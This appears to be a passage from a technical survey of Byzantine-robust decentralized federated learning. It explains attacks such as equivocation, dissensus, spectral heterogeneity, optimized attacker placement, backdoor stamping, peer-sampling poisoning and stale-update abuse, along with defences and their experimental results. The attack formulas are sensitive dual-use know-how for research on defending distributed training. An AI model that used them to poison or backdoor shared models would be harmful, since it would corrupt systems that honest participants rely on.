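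These formulas are upper bounds, and Thijs Vogels, Hadrien Hendrikx and Martin Jaggi reported in 2022 that the spectral gap does not predict how well a network performs in deep learning, even when there are no attackers and all nodes draw on the same data. A network with twice the gap of another will not necessarily train faster or end with half the error. Standard bounds on gossip training, such as one in *Decentralized gradient methods* (2020), get worse as the gap shrinks, and earlier theorists had concluded that the step length should be proportional to the square root of the gap. On a ring of 32 nodes with equal weights, steps would then be about a ninth as long as on a complete network. The impossibility proofs are unaffected by the 2022 finding, since they do not depend on how fast training converges.

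### When the plain weighted mean does better

Robust rules may also be the wrong choice if the threat is weaker than a Byzantine node. In label poisoning, some nodes train on wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol. For example, users of a social media platform might mark harmful posts as safe to mislead a moderation model. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* that the ordinary gossip average can outperform robust rules against such attacks, and that its final error does not depend on the shape of the network.

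Symmetric mixing weights preserve the average over all n nodes, so a poisoned node's gradients count for only 1/n in the long run, however central its position is. Let δ be the fraction of nodes that have poisoned labels, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and the honest average gradient. Averaging over all nodes then shifts the gradient from the honest average by at most δA, which leaves a squared error on the order of δ²A².

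The error of robust rules depends instead on the local share of poisoned nodes. Let δₘₐₓ be the largest fraction of poisoned nodes in any group made up of an honest node and its neighbours, and let ξ be the largest distance between one honest node's gradient and the honest average. For rules that return the honest vector whenever all honest inputs agree and form a majority, the best possible error is on the order of δₘₐₓ²ξ². This class includes the trimmed mean and iterative outlier scissor but not ClippedGossip. If the nodes' data differ so much that A and ξ are of similar size, the weighted mean has the better bound whenever δ is below δₘₐₓ.

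The difference is largest when one poisoned node is linked to many poorly connected honest nodes. Peng and colleagues tested a "fan", in which nine honest nodes form a chain and a poisoned node is linked to all of them. One node in ten is poisoned overall, but the local share is one in three for the nodes at the ends of the chain. In this network, the order of the error is about 11 times as large for the robust rules as for the weighted mean. The robust rules' guarantees also require a better connected honest subgraph than this chain.

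In the experiments, the researchers trained a simple classifier on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The poisoned node reversed the order of its labels, so on MNIST it labelled 0s as 9s and 1s as 8s. When no two nodes shared a class, the weighted mean was the most accurate method on the fan, while the trimmed mean and iterative outlier scissor lost much of their accuracy.

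The weighted mean also did best on a line network where the poisoned node separated the honest nodes into two groups. No method could work there against a Byzantine node, which could block all communication between the groups. A node with poisoned labels still averages and forwards its neighbours' models correctly, so each group continues to learn from the other. Robust rules lose this advantage when they reject its messages.

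The results depended heavily on how the data were divided among nodes. With identically distributed data, robust rules such as iterative outlier scissor beat the weighted mean on the fan, and all methods performed well on a denser network of two groups. When the data differed moderately between nodes, iterative outlier scissor was still among the two most accurate methods on that denser network. The weighted mean is therefore a reasonable choice only where the data differ greatly and nodes cannot send false models.

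## Sending different neighbours different models

A server sends every client the same model, but a Byzantine node in a gossip network can send each neighbour a different one, which is called equivocation. Each message may look as if it came from an honest node with slightly unusual data, so the contradiction can be detected only by comparing messages. Equivocation lets an attacker keep the honest nodes' models apart, so that each node trains mostly on its own data and drifts towards a model that suits only that data. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, note that attackers can therefore do much more harm than they could as clients of a server.

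Gaucher and colleagues distinguish Byzantine nodes, which can send each neighbour a different value, from "malicious" nodes, which send every neighbour the same false value. A Byzantine node with ten links can do as much damage as ten Byzantine nodes with one link each.

### The dissensus attack

In a plain gossip step, the honest neighbours of node i pull its model by

pᵢ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ(xₖ − xᵢ), summed over honest neighbours k.

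If its Byzantine neighbours, with total weight bᵢ, all send it the vector z, they add a pull of bᵢ(z − xᵢ). In the dissensus attack, which He and colleagues introduced, they choose

z = xᵢ − εpᵢ/bᵢ,

where ε sets the strength of the attack. The node then moves to

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ + pᵢ − εpᵢ = xᵢ + (1 − ε)pᵢ.

With ε = 1, the false pull cancels the honest one and the node keeps its own model, as if it had no neighbours. A smaller ε slows agreement, and a larger one drives the node's model away from those of its honest neighbours.

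Suppose four honest nodes form a chain A–B–C–D and hold the values 0, 6, 3 and 9, and one Byzantine node is linked to all four. Every link has a mixing weight of 1/4, and each node gives the remaining weight to its own value. Disagreement, again measured as the sum of squared distances from the honest mean, starts at 45.

| Strength ε | Attacker sends to A, B, C, D | Honest values after one step | Disagreement |
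|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0, 6, 3, 9 | 1.5, 3.75, 5.25, 7.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | −3, 10.5, −1.5, 12 | 0.75, 4.88, 4.13, 8.25 | 28.4 |
| 1 | −6, 15, −6, 15 | 0, 6, 3, 9 | 45 |
| 2 | −12, 24, −15, 21 | −1.5, 8.25, 0.75, 10.5 | 100.1 |

At half strength, the false messages are hard to spot. Node A holds 0 and receives 6 from B and −3 from the attacker, so the false value is closer to A's own value than the honest one is. B holds 6 and receives 0 from A and 10.5 from the attacker, so the false value is again closer. A rule that drops the farthest value would discard an honest neighbour's value at all four nodes.

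An older "zero-sum" attack by Peng and Ling (2020) makes the values a node receives add up to zero. If every honest value in the example were 100 higher, B's neighbours would hold 100 and 103, and the zero-sum attacker would have to send B −203. The half-strength dissensus message would be 110.5, which is much less conspicuous.

The honest mean is 4.5 in every row of the table. Honest nodes weight each other equally, so their pulls add up to zero, and so do the attacker's reversed copies. He and colleagues conclude that dissensus has no effect on plain gossip in a complete network. However, this cancellation preserves only the mean. By the formula above, an attack with ε = 1 also leaves every node in a complete network with its old model. The cancellation makes the attack harmless only if all nodes receive one shared average, as they do from a server.

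### Pushing along the weakest cut

Gaucher and colleagues derive dissensus in a different way, which also shows how to improve on it. They measure the disagreement across honest links as Σ wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² and look for the small push on each node that most increases this sum after one gossip step. For node i, that push is in the direction Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ), directly away from its honest neighbours, which is the direction dissensus uses.

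But honest nodes keep gossiping, and later steps may quickly undo the damage. The speed depends on the pattern of the differences. Any set of values on the network is a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of the honest subgraph's Laplacian, and a gossip step with step length η multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ. An attacker who wants the most disagreement s steps later should therefore weight each pattern by

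μ(1 − ημ)²ˢ⁺¹.

Patterns in which neighbours differ sharply have a large μ and fade quickly. As s grows, the pattern with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue outweighs all the others. That eigenvalue is the algebraic connectivity, and its pattern is called the Fiedler vector, e. The spectral heterogeneity attack pushes node i in the direction

aᵢ = eᵢ Σⱼ eⱼxⱼ.

The signs of the entries in e divide the network into two parts with few links between them, and the attack pushes the parts away from each other. Nodes within a part move in the same direction, so they can't pull one another back, and only the few links between the parts counteract the attack.

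For the chain, e is about (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65), so the attacker pushes A and B down and C and D up. Dissensus instead pushes A and C down and B and D up, and the links A–B and C–D undo most of the damage. For a fair comparison, the attacker sends −6, −3, 12 and 15 to A, B, C and D, so that each message is the same distance from the receiver's own value as under dissensus with ε = 1. Only the directions at B and C differ. The attacker acts for one step, after which the honest nodes gossip undisturbed.

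| Attack | Disagreement after the attacked step | After one more step | After five more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| Dissensus | 45 | 19.1 | 5.3 |
| Spectral heterogeneity | 58.5 | 41.1 | 11.6 |

To carry out the dissensus attack, an attacker needs to know the models of the victim and its honest neighbours. Spectral heterogeneity is the better attack, but it requires knowing every honest model and the structure of the honest subgraph.

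### Damage in training

He et al. used the dissensus attack in the two-clique test of ClippedGossip, where accuracy fell sharply as they added attackers. They set ε to 1.5, enough to make plain gossip move models apart, and the Byzantine weight reached one half. The average of all honest models was less accurate than the average within either clique, so a node that checked only its own clique's average model would have missed part of the damage.

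Gaucher and colleagues compared gossip rules on MNIST under spectral heterogeneity, an attack aimed at the network's weakest links. They also tested dissensus and two attacks that other researchers had designed against central servers, "a little is enough" and "fall of empires". After 300 steps, spectral heterogeneity had done more damage than dissensus or "a little is enough" to every rule except CS+.

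All four attacks in this comparison used equivocation, so the results show that the direction in which false messages push the victim's model matters, but they don't show how much equivocation itself adds. Gaucher and colleagues adapted the borrowed attacks so that each false message started from the victim's own model, because on a sparse network that model can be far from the network-wide average. They suggest that the spectral attack did so well because MNIST is an easy task, which leaves the network's connectivity as the main limit.

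### Agreeing on one list of updates

One remedy is reliable broadcast, which lowers the number of nodes needed for asynchronous approximate agreement from 5f + 1 to 4f + 1. Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, add a vote on which updates to use. In their system, DFL-C, a round works as follows:

1. Every node starts from the same model, trains it on its own data and sends out the update by reliable broadcast.
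2. The nodes vote on which updates have arrived, and agree on a common list of at least n − f.
3. Each node computes the same weighted average of the listed updates, so all honest nodes end the round with identical models.

DFL-C needs n ≥ 3f + 1, which also ensures that fewer than half the listed updates are Byzantine. The weights in step 3 come from trust scores, which fall when a node's update is far from the others or changes abruptly between rounds.

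With ten nodes training on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, DFL-C came close to the accuracy of centralized training without attacks, even when the Byzantine nodes equivocated. A version without trust scores did too, which suggests that the common list was enough to stop equivocation.

Li and colleagues also compared DFL-C with BALANCE, the gossip rule that accepts only nearby models, this time with attackers that flipped labels. When the nodes' data differed strongly, DFL-C reached 68% accuracy, while BALANCE nodes averaged 55% and ranged from 35% to 69%. Part of this gap comes from access to data, since each BALANCE node received models from only five neighbours. Even without attackers, DFL-C reached 69% and BALANCE 63%.

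Agreement requires every node to communicate with every other, and Li and colleagues tested at most 13 nodes. It took tens of milliseconds for LeNet-5, a small image classifier, but seconds to tens of seconds for models the size of ResNets. They call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round of training took one to four hours. But training took only 3–10 seconds on their graphics processors, so agreeing on a ResNet update could take longer than computing it.

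### Comparing signed messages

Signatures can expose equivocation without a vote. Each node signs its model together with the round number, and neighbours compare what they received. Two different models signed by the same node for the same round prove that it equivocated. In the half-strength example, A and B would catch the attacker as soon as they compared −3 with 10.5. They could compare short fingerprints of the messages to avoid sending whole models again.

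Signatures also make it easier to compare messages across the network. Without them, a receiver needs 2f + 1 separate paths from the sender, so that correct copies outnumber any that Byzantine nodes have altered. A signed message needs only one path of honest nodes, because nobody can alter it undetected. The network therefore only has to stay connected after losing any f nodes.

However, every node must know which key belongs to whom, the requirement that He and colleagues consider unrealistic for general networks. Detection may also come too late in an asynchronous network, because the neighbours may have used the false models before their comparisons arrive. The proof can still justify excluding the attacker from later rounds. For example, DFL-C sets an exposed node's trust score to zero for a fixed number of rounds.

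### A channel that everyone hears

On some networks, the channel can prevent equivocation. Khan, Tseng and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Arbitrary Directed Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, study networks in which all of a node's neighbours receive each of its messages identically, as they might over radio. Three nodes can then agree on one bit even if one of them is Byzantine, whereas private links would require four nodes. Each node broadcasts its bit, all of them hear the same three bits, and the honest nodes take the majority.

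In larger networks, messages must pass through other nodes, and a Byzantine node can still misreport the messages it received. The table gives the requirements for exact agreement in a synchronous network with two-way links. Connectivity here means the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network.

| Channel | Nodes needed | Connectivity needed | For f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private links | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 13 nodes, connectivity 9 |
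| Private links with signatures | 2f + 1 | f + 1 | 9 nodes, connectivity 5 |
| Local broadcast | 2f + 1, each with at least 2f neighbours | 3f/2 rounded down, plus 1 | 9 nodes, connectivity 7 |

A ring of any size can therefore tolerate one Byzantine node with local broadcast, whereas with private links every node would need at least three neighbours to tolerate one.

Khan and colleagues extend the result to one-way links, which can arise when some radios are stronger than others. They require that, for any division of the nodes into two groups and any set of up to f suspects, one group can reach every non-suspect in the other by f + 1 separate paths. These paths may start at a suspect but not pass through one. The corresponding condition for private links also forbids starting at a suspect. Local broadcast allows it because all of a Byzantine node's neighbours hear the same message.

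These results concern exact agreement on a single bit among nodes that know the whole network and relay messages. Repeated averaging has different requirements. The results also assume that every neighbour receives every message correctly, so lost packets or a directional antenna could make equivocation possible again.

### When everyone hears the same lie

If the attacker on the chain has to send all four nodes the same value, the disagreement after one step of plain gossip is 9.6, whatever that value is. This is lower than the 19.1 without an attack, because the attacker pulls all the nodes towards the same point. But the mean moves a quarter of the way towards the attacker's value, so sending 100 raises it from 4.5 to 28.4. The nodes therefore still need a robust aggregation rule, even though the attacker can no longer drive them apart.

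*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), the paper that introduced UBAR, proves that under plain averaging one Byzantine node can also alter the model of an honest node several links away. Each link multiplies the attacker's change by that link's mixing weight. With weights of 1/4, an attacker two links away from its target has to shift its own message by 16 to shift the target's model by 1.

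DFL-C's tests show the same weakness in training. When attackers flipped labels, the version without trust scores was clearly less accurate than the full system, even though its honest nodes all used the same list of updates. The original "Fall of empires" attack does not need equivocation either, since all the attackers send the same reversed average, scaled down until it resembles an honest update.

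In the sample-duplicating attack, the Byzantine nodes choose one honest node and copy its messages. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) includes this attack in its experiments. If two of ten nodes do this in a complete network with equal weights, the chosen node's model makes up 3/10 of the average, instead of the 1/8 it would get if only the eight honest nodes were averaged. Each copied message is a real honest model, so a rule that filters out unusual values has little to detect.

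Several attackers can also split the network without any of them equivocating. Suppose one Byzantine node is linked only to A and B and sends −6 to both, while another is linked only to C and D and sends 15 to both. With the same link weights as before, the honest values become 0, 0.75, 8.25 and 9, and the disagreement rises from 45 to 68.6. Comparing messages from the same sender would not expose this attack, because each attacker sends the same value to all its neighbours.

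## Where the attacker sits, and choosing peers at random

An attacker who can choose which machines to compromise also chooses where false messages enter the network. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) surveyed earlier papers and found that most published tests ignore that choice. UBAR was tested with Byzantine nodes placed at random, BALANCE and CS+ with positions fixed by hand, and ClippedGossip with both kinds of placement. Position makes no difference in the complete networks that El-Mhamdi and colleagues use, because every node is linked to every other. It does matter in sparse networks, yet Sinha and colleagues placed the attackers at random on their ring when they tested FedSharp in November 2026.

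### Scoring a set of positions

Gabrielli and Tolomei score a set of attackers by its Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI), the average exposure of honest nodes to those attackers over a whole training run:

BPI = (1/h) Σₜ Σᵢ Σₖ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ, summed over steps t = 1 to T, honest nodes i and Byzantine nodes k.

W is the matrix of mixing weights. The entry (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ of its t-th power is the total weight, over all routes, with which node k's model reaches node i after exactly t gossip steps. If every attacker added the same error to its messages in each round, and only gossip changed the models, the average honest model would shift by BPI times that error. Computing BPI requires only the network and the number of rounds, without any training.

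Suppose a ring has six nodes, two of them Byzantine, and every weight is 1/3. Over two steps, an attacker has a total weight of 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9 on each direct neighbour and 1/9 on each node two links away. If the attackers are next to each other, the four honest nodes have exposures of 6/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 6/9, so BPI is 0.39. If they are opposite each other, every honest node has an exposure of 6/9 and BPI is 0.67. The Byzantine weight b is 1/3 in both cases, although the opposite placement also splits the honest nodes into two separate pairs.

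A node's influence also depends on how many links it has. In a star-shaped gossip network with one hub and nine outer nodes, the usual rule for mixing weights gives every link a weight of 1/10. The weight that other nodes give the hub's model adds up to 9/10 across the nine outer nodes, while an outer node's model gets 1/10, from the hub.

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five nodes out of 50, and the number grows quickly with network size. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore build the set greedily, adding whichever node raises BPI most, and then swap single nodes in and out until no swap improves the score.

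### Losses by placement

They compared BPI with random placement, with three standard measures of how central a node is, and with a rule that spreads attackers apart. That rule comes from Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*. It draws a region of n/f nearby nodes around each candidate and picks attackers whose regions overlap as little as possible.

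Each network had 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, with four to five links per node on average. The honest nodes used plain gossip and trained on identically distributed MNIST data for 30 rounds. In one attack, the Byzantine nodes all shifted their models in the same random direction. In the other, they planted a backdoor by stamping a small white square on a fifth of their training images and labelling those images 0. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points and the percentage of stamped test images that the honest nodes' models classified as 0.

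| Network | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, BPI | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, most links | Backdoor, spread apart | Backdoor, BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten cliques | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (ten cliques, each linked to four others) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free (a few hubs with many links) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
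| Five loosely linked communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core of ten nodes with 40 around it | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Random points, linked if close | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

Placement matters most in networks with hubs or a core, where a random choice usually picks a node with few links. In those networks, BPI roughly tripled the backdoor's success. In the first two networks, the positions are much alike, and BPI gained little over random placement. Of these small differences, only the one in accuracy on the ring of cliques exceeds the uncertainty of five runs.

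Central positions can even be worse for the attacker than random ones. Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores, so the top nodes tend to cluster and poison the same few neighbours. On the network of random points, the backdoor reached only 14.7% with this placement. Piaseczny and colleagues had seen the same effect when a similar network of 25 nodes, five of them adversarial, trained on Fashion-MNIST. Honest nodes ended at 34.3% accuracy with the most central attackers, 21.4% with random ones and 20.6% with attackers spread apart. Compared with random placement, spreading the attackers apart mainly made the damage come sooner.

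Placing attackers well requires a map of the network that stays accurate. Piaseczny and colleagues also removed nodes and links at random after the attacker had chosen its positions. On the network of random points, careful placement lost more of its advantage as more nodes and links failed. On a scale-free network, random placement gave the lowest final accuracy in all but the mildest of four settings.

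### How backdoors spread

A backdoor spreads beyond the attackers' own neighbours because an honest node that averages in a poisoned model absorbs part of the backdoor and passes it on in its next message. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that on a ring the effect faded some hops away from the source, which is why the attacker's position matters so much in a short training run.

In a longer run with a stronger attack, the attackers' position mostly affects how quickly the attack succeeds. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023), three attackers in a network of 60 nodes multiplied their poisoned updates by ten. When the models had reached 90–93% accuracy on clean images of digits, attackers chosen for their central positions were about twice as successful as randomly chosen ones. By 97% accuracy the gap had closed, and the backdoor worked almost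 every time wherever the attackers sat. Attackers who could see only a fifth of the network did nearly as well in the end, with a 98% success rate compared with 99%.

Syros and colleagues say scale-free networks are the most vulnerable because of their hubs. But their scale-free network had 576 links, compared with 360 for a small-world network (mostly local links with a few long-range ones) and 166 for a random one, so part of the difference may come from density. Gabrielli and Tolomei used networks of similar density, and hubs still gave the attacker a large advantage.

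The trimmed mean did not stop the backdoor in these tests, but it dropped only one value from each end. The average node had 12 neighbours and a tenth of all nodes were malicious, so many nodes probably had two or more malicious neighbours. When each node instead clipped its neighbours' updates to a length of 0.1 and its own to a length of 1, the backdoor's success fell to zero after 200 rounds, with 96% accuracy on clean images. Clipping works particularly well against updates that attackers have multiplied, so this result may not hold for attackers who keep theirs small.

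### Moving the attackers under a robust rule

BPI assumes plain averaging, but its placements also defeated BALANCE, a robust rule. Gabrielli and Tolomei rebuilt two networks from the original BALANCE tests, each with 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine. With the attackers in their original positions, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random network and 16.0% on a ring. Moving the attackers to the positions BPI recommends raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%.

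In some cases, BALANCE let through more of the backdoor than plain averaging did. Its settings may explain this. A node accepted any neighbour whose model differed from its own by at most 1.5 times the length of its own model, and this limit had fallen only to 0.91 times by the end. The node then gave the accepted models a combined weight of 3/4, whereas plain averaging on a ring gives the two neighbours a combined 2/3. If a node rejected one honest neighbour, a Byzantine neighbour on the other side would get the full 3/4. The experiment shows that a good result with hand-placed attackers is weak evidence about the worst case, but it covers only one rule on two small networks, so other robust rules may not fail the same way.

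### A new network every round

If the network changes at random in every round, as in epidemic learning, no position stays valuable to an attacker. In the original version (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, *Epidemic Learning*, 2023), each node sends its model to s randomly chosen nodes per round and averages the models it receives. This version was designed to speed up training and assumed no attackers. With 96 nodes on CIFAR-10, it reached 65.3% accuracy after 3,000 rounds, compared with 63.4% on a fixed random network and 61.8% on a fixed network whose two halves had only two links between them.

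Sending models, or "pushing", is unsafe with Byzantine nodes because they can ignore the limit and send to everyone. Suppose 10 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and s is 15. An honest node receives about 13.5 honest models per round, but all 10 attackers can send to it every round, so they supply about 40% of the models it combines, including its own. De Vos and colleagues suggest letting a busy node stop accepting models after a set number. With Byzantine nodes, that would make things worse, because the attackers could send first and use up the quota.

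In Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), by El Mrini and colleagues, each honest node takes a training step with momentum, requests models from s randomly chosen nodes, and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Because nodes request models instead of pushing them, an attacker can send its model to an honest node only when asked. In the same example, an honest node hears from 1.5 attackers per round on average, instead of all ten. The guarantee holds even if the set of attackers changes between rounds, as long as there are never more than f of them.

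### Counting the attackers drawn

The number of attackers in one draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a group without putting anyone back. The probability of drawing exactly k is

P(k) = C(f, k) · C(n − 1 − f, s − k) / C(n − 1, s),

where C(a, c) is the number of ways to choose c items out of a. The average is not enough, because one bad draw can ruin a node's model, which then spreads. Let f̂ be the largest number of attackers that any honest node draws in any round. The robust rule has to tolerate f̂ Byzantine models out of s + 1, so f̂/(s + 1) must be below 1/2.

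With n = 100, f = 10 and s = 15, honest nodes make 90 × 200 = 18,000 draws in a run of 200 rounds. The formula gives a probability of about 1 in 680,000 that a single draw contains eight or more attackers, so the chance of this happening at least once in the run is at most 2.6%. A draw with seven or more occurs in about half of all runs, so the rule must tolerate f̂ = 7, which leaves nine honest models out of 16.

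The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. El Mrini and colleagues prove that, for all draws to be safe with probability p, it is enough that

s ≥ max{ 1/(1/2 − f/n)², 3n/f } · ln(4Th/(1 − p)) + 2,

with the first term on the right rounded up. For 100,000 nodes, a tenth of them Byzantine, 200 rounds and p = 0.95, this gives s = 635. Doubling the network adds only about 21. The bound is very loose, however. In the authors' simulation of this network, s = 30 kept an honest majority in every draw, and the exact formula puts the chance of failure at about 7% at most. For the network of 100 nodes the bound asks for 428 peers, more than exist.

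Small samples can increase the error even when every sample has an honest majority. RPEL's error floor is on the order of ((f̂ + 1)/(s + 1))ζ², where ζ² measures heterogeneity. With s = 15 in the example, the factor is 8/16, compared with 11/100 if every node pulled from all the others. The convergence proof also requires the robust rule's worst-case squared error, divided by the variance of the honest models, to be below 1/6. Given the limit that Bareilles and colleagues derived for any such rule, this is possible only if fewer than one in eight of the combined models are Byzantine.

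### RPEL in experiments

The experiments went well beyond that limit. On MNIST, RPEL kept high accuracy with 10 Byzantine nodes out of 100 and with 6 out of 30, using s = 15 in both cases. The attackers knew every honest update and could send each node something different. They used sign flipping, "fall of empires" and "a little is enough". On CIFAR-10, with 3 Byzantine nodes out of 20, pulling from 6 peers gave close to 75% accuracy, about the same as pulling from all 19, and took 120 model transfers per round instead of 380.

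El Mrini and colleagues also ran CS+, ClippedGossip and a version of NNA on fixed random networks with the same communication budget as RPEL. RPEL was more accurate, especially with few links, and its worst-off node did better too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fixed networks, because the honest nodes were not always well enough connected for those methods' guarantees to hold. But the attackers were placed at random, and careful placement would have made the fixed networks do worse.

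Redrawing the network also means that distance from an attacker no longer protects a node. A backdoor that would fade a few hops from its source on a fixed ring can reach any node that pulls from an attacker. The tests of RPEL measured accuracy rather than backdoor success, so it is unknown how well RPEL resists backdoors.

The method also assumes that any node can contact any other equally easily. Sensors with short-range radios can reach only nearby nodes, so the limits on fixed networks still apply to them. Each node must also be able to choose its peers at random without attackers biasing the choice.

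### Attacks on peer sampling

In a large open network, no node has a complete and current list of members. Each node instead keeps a short list of identifiers, called its view, and updates it by gossip, pushing its own identifier to other nodes and pulling parts of their views. *SecureCyclon* (2023) points out that such protocols are easy targets because they depend on cooperation.

Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues (2009), in *Brahms*, describe two attacks. In one, push flooding, attackers send a single honest node so many Byzantine identifiers that they fill its view. The victim then pushes its own identifier only to Byzantine nodes, so it gradually disappears from honest nodes' views and becomes isolated. The attackers can then move on to the next victim.

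In the other attack, Byzantine nodes answer every pull with only Byzantine identifiers. If a share x of the entries in honest views is Byzantine, a share x of pulls reaches attackers and returns only Byzantine identifiers, while the remaining pulls return views in which a share x is Byzantine. The new share is x + (1 − x)x. If nodes rely on pulls alone, a starting share of 10% rises to 19%, 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% in five rounds.

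RPEL would fail long before that. Suppose biased views made nodes in the example draw attackers as often as if 20 of the other 99 nodes were Byzantine, instead of 10. The chance of drawing eight or more attackers would rise from 1 in 680,000 to about 1 in 520, and such draws would occur about 35 times in a run of 200 rounds.

### Sampling that resists bias

Brahms counters these attacks partly by requiring work for each push, such as solving a small computing puzzle, so attackers can't flood everyone at once. Views will still be biased, so Brahms also corrects the bias with separate "samplers". Each sampler picks a random hash function, which turns every identifier into a number, and keeps whichever identifier has produced the smallest number so far. Repeating an identifier doesn't help an attacker, because it produces the same number every time. Once a sampler has received every identifier,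 it is equally likely to hold any of them.

Nodes also refill a small part of their view, say 10%, from these samples. This lets a node recover if gossip has filled the rest of its view with Byzantine entries. Newcomers are the most exposed because their samplers are still empty. Bortnikov and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, an attacked newcomer will, in expectation, gather enough good samples before the attackers fill its view. Views need only hold on the order of the cube root of n entries. Simulations with up to 4,000 nodes support the analysis.

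These guarantees require that honest nodes stay connected and that each node has only one identity, which rules out large Sybil attacks. They also don't quite fit RPEL, which needs new peers every round, because a sampler keeps the same identifier once it has processed every identifier in the network. A node would have to restart its samplers regularly or draw from a much longer list of samples, and a restarted sampler gives biased samples until it has again processed enough of the network's identifiers.

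Later systems add trusted parties. *RAPTEE* (2022) uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with. In *AUPE* (2026), trusted nodes work together to correct the bias, and *Hopper* (2026) aims for the same kind of correction with limited memory. These systems protect the sampling better, but they rely on trusted hardware that some participants may not have.

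### Choosing peers by similarity or trust

Nodes may also want to choose peers whose models are useful to them. *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (2026) picks some of each node's neighbours by comparing models and adds others at random. Without the random links, the network could split into clusters that never exchange updates. An attacker could craft a model that scores well in the comparison, and the random links again depend on secure sampling.

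In mobile networks, Byzantine nodes can also lie about which nodes are linked. Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, note that recovering the exact map of links despite f Byzantine nodes requires a network that stays connected after any 2f nodes are removed. Their system, DMTT, does not attempt exact recovery. Each device observes its direct links itself and accepts signed reports about other links only if enough witnesses support them. It also keeps a trust score for every reporter. For instance, if node j has just delivered a message to node i but leaves i off its list of neighbours, j's score falls. The device then learns only from reachable peers that it trusts and whose models suit its own data.

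In a simulation of 100 devices learning to recognise human activities from sensor data, DMTT kept the honest devices' accuracy above 86% on one dataset and 82% on another as the Byzantine share rose from 10% to 80%. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to chance. Krum, BALANCE and UBAR did not consistently beat training alone, and at the highest Byzantine shares DMTT did little better than training alone.

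The attackers in this test were easy to catch. They sent random noise as models and claimed links only to one another, so every message they delivered to an honest device contradicted their own list of links. An attacker that listed everyone it contacted and added false links to other devices would pass that check, and only the witness reports could expose it.

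## Poisoning through late updates

An attacker can choose when to send its messages as well as its position in the network. Timing matters little when training runs in rounds, because each node's update counts once per round. In asynchronous training, the model changes as soon as an update arrives, so timing affects how much an update counts and how easily it passes for an honest one. Nearly all defences against attacks that exploit timing assume an honest central server.

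### Updates from old copies

A gradient with a staleness of k comes from the copy of the model k updates ago, so the server's step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ g(xₜ₋ₖ).

For the loss x²/2, the gradient at x is x itself. Suppose the step length γ is 0.5 and a slow node fetches the model at x = 10. Three updates from faster nodes then move the model to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, close to the minimum at 0. When the slow node's gradient of 10 arrives, it moves the model to 1.25 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.75.

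The usual remedy is to multiply the step by a damping factor Λ(k), which is 1 for a fresh gradient and shrinks as k grows. With Λ(k) = 1/(1 + k), the late gradient's step is a quarter of its full size and moves the model to 0 instead of −3.75.

*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) compared damping factors on CIFAR-100 with an average staleness of 12 steps. Training diverged without damping. Multiplying each gradient by e^(−0.2k), where k is its staleness, gave faster training than multiplying it by 1/(1 + k). The factor e^(−0.5k) slowed training because it reduced a gradient 12 steps old to 0.25% of its original size. When staleness was much higher, 1/(1 + k) did better than e^(−0.2k), which then also shrank gradients too much.

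### What asynchrony gives an attacker

Robust aggregation rules compare the updates in a batch, but an asynchronous server receives them one at a time. The server could compare each gradient with the previous few, but the same Byzantine node may have sent all of those, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Zeno++*.

Honest gradients also become harder to recognise. In the example, a fresh gradient would be 1.25 but the slow node honestly sends 10, so a server that tolerates slow nodes has to accept values far from the fresh one. Damping doesn't solve this problem if nodes report their own staleness, as they do in the system of Damaskinos and colleagues, because a Byzantine node can claim that it used the latest copy and get full weight.

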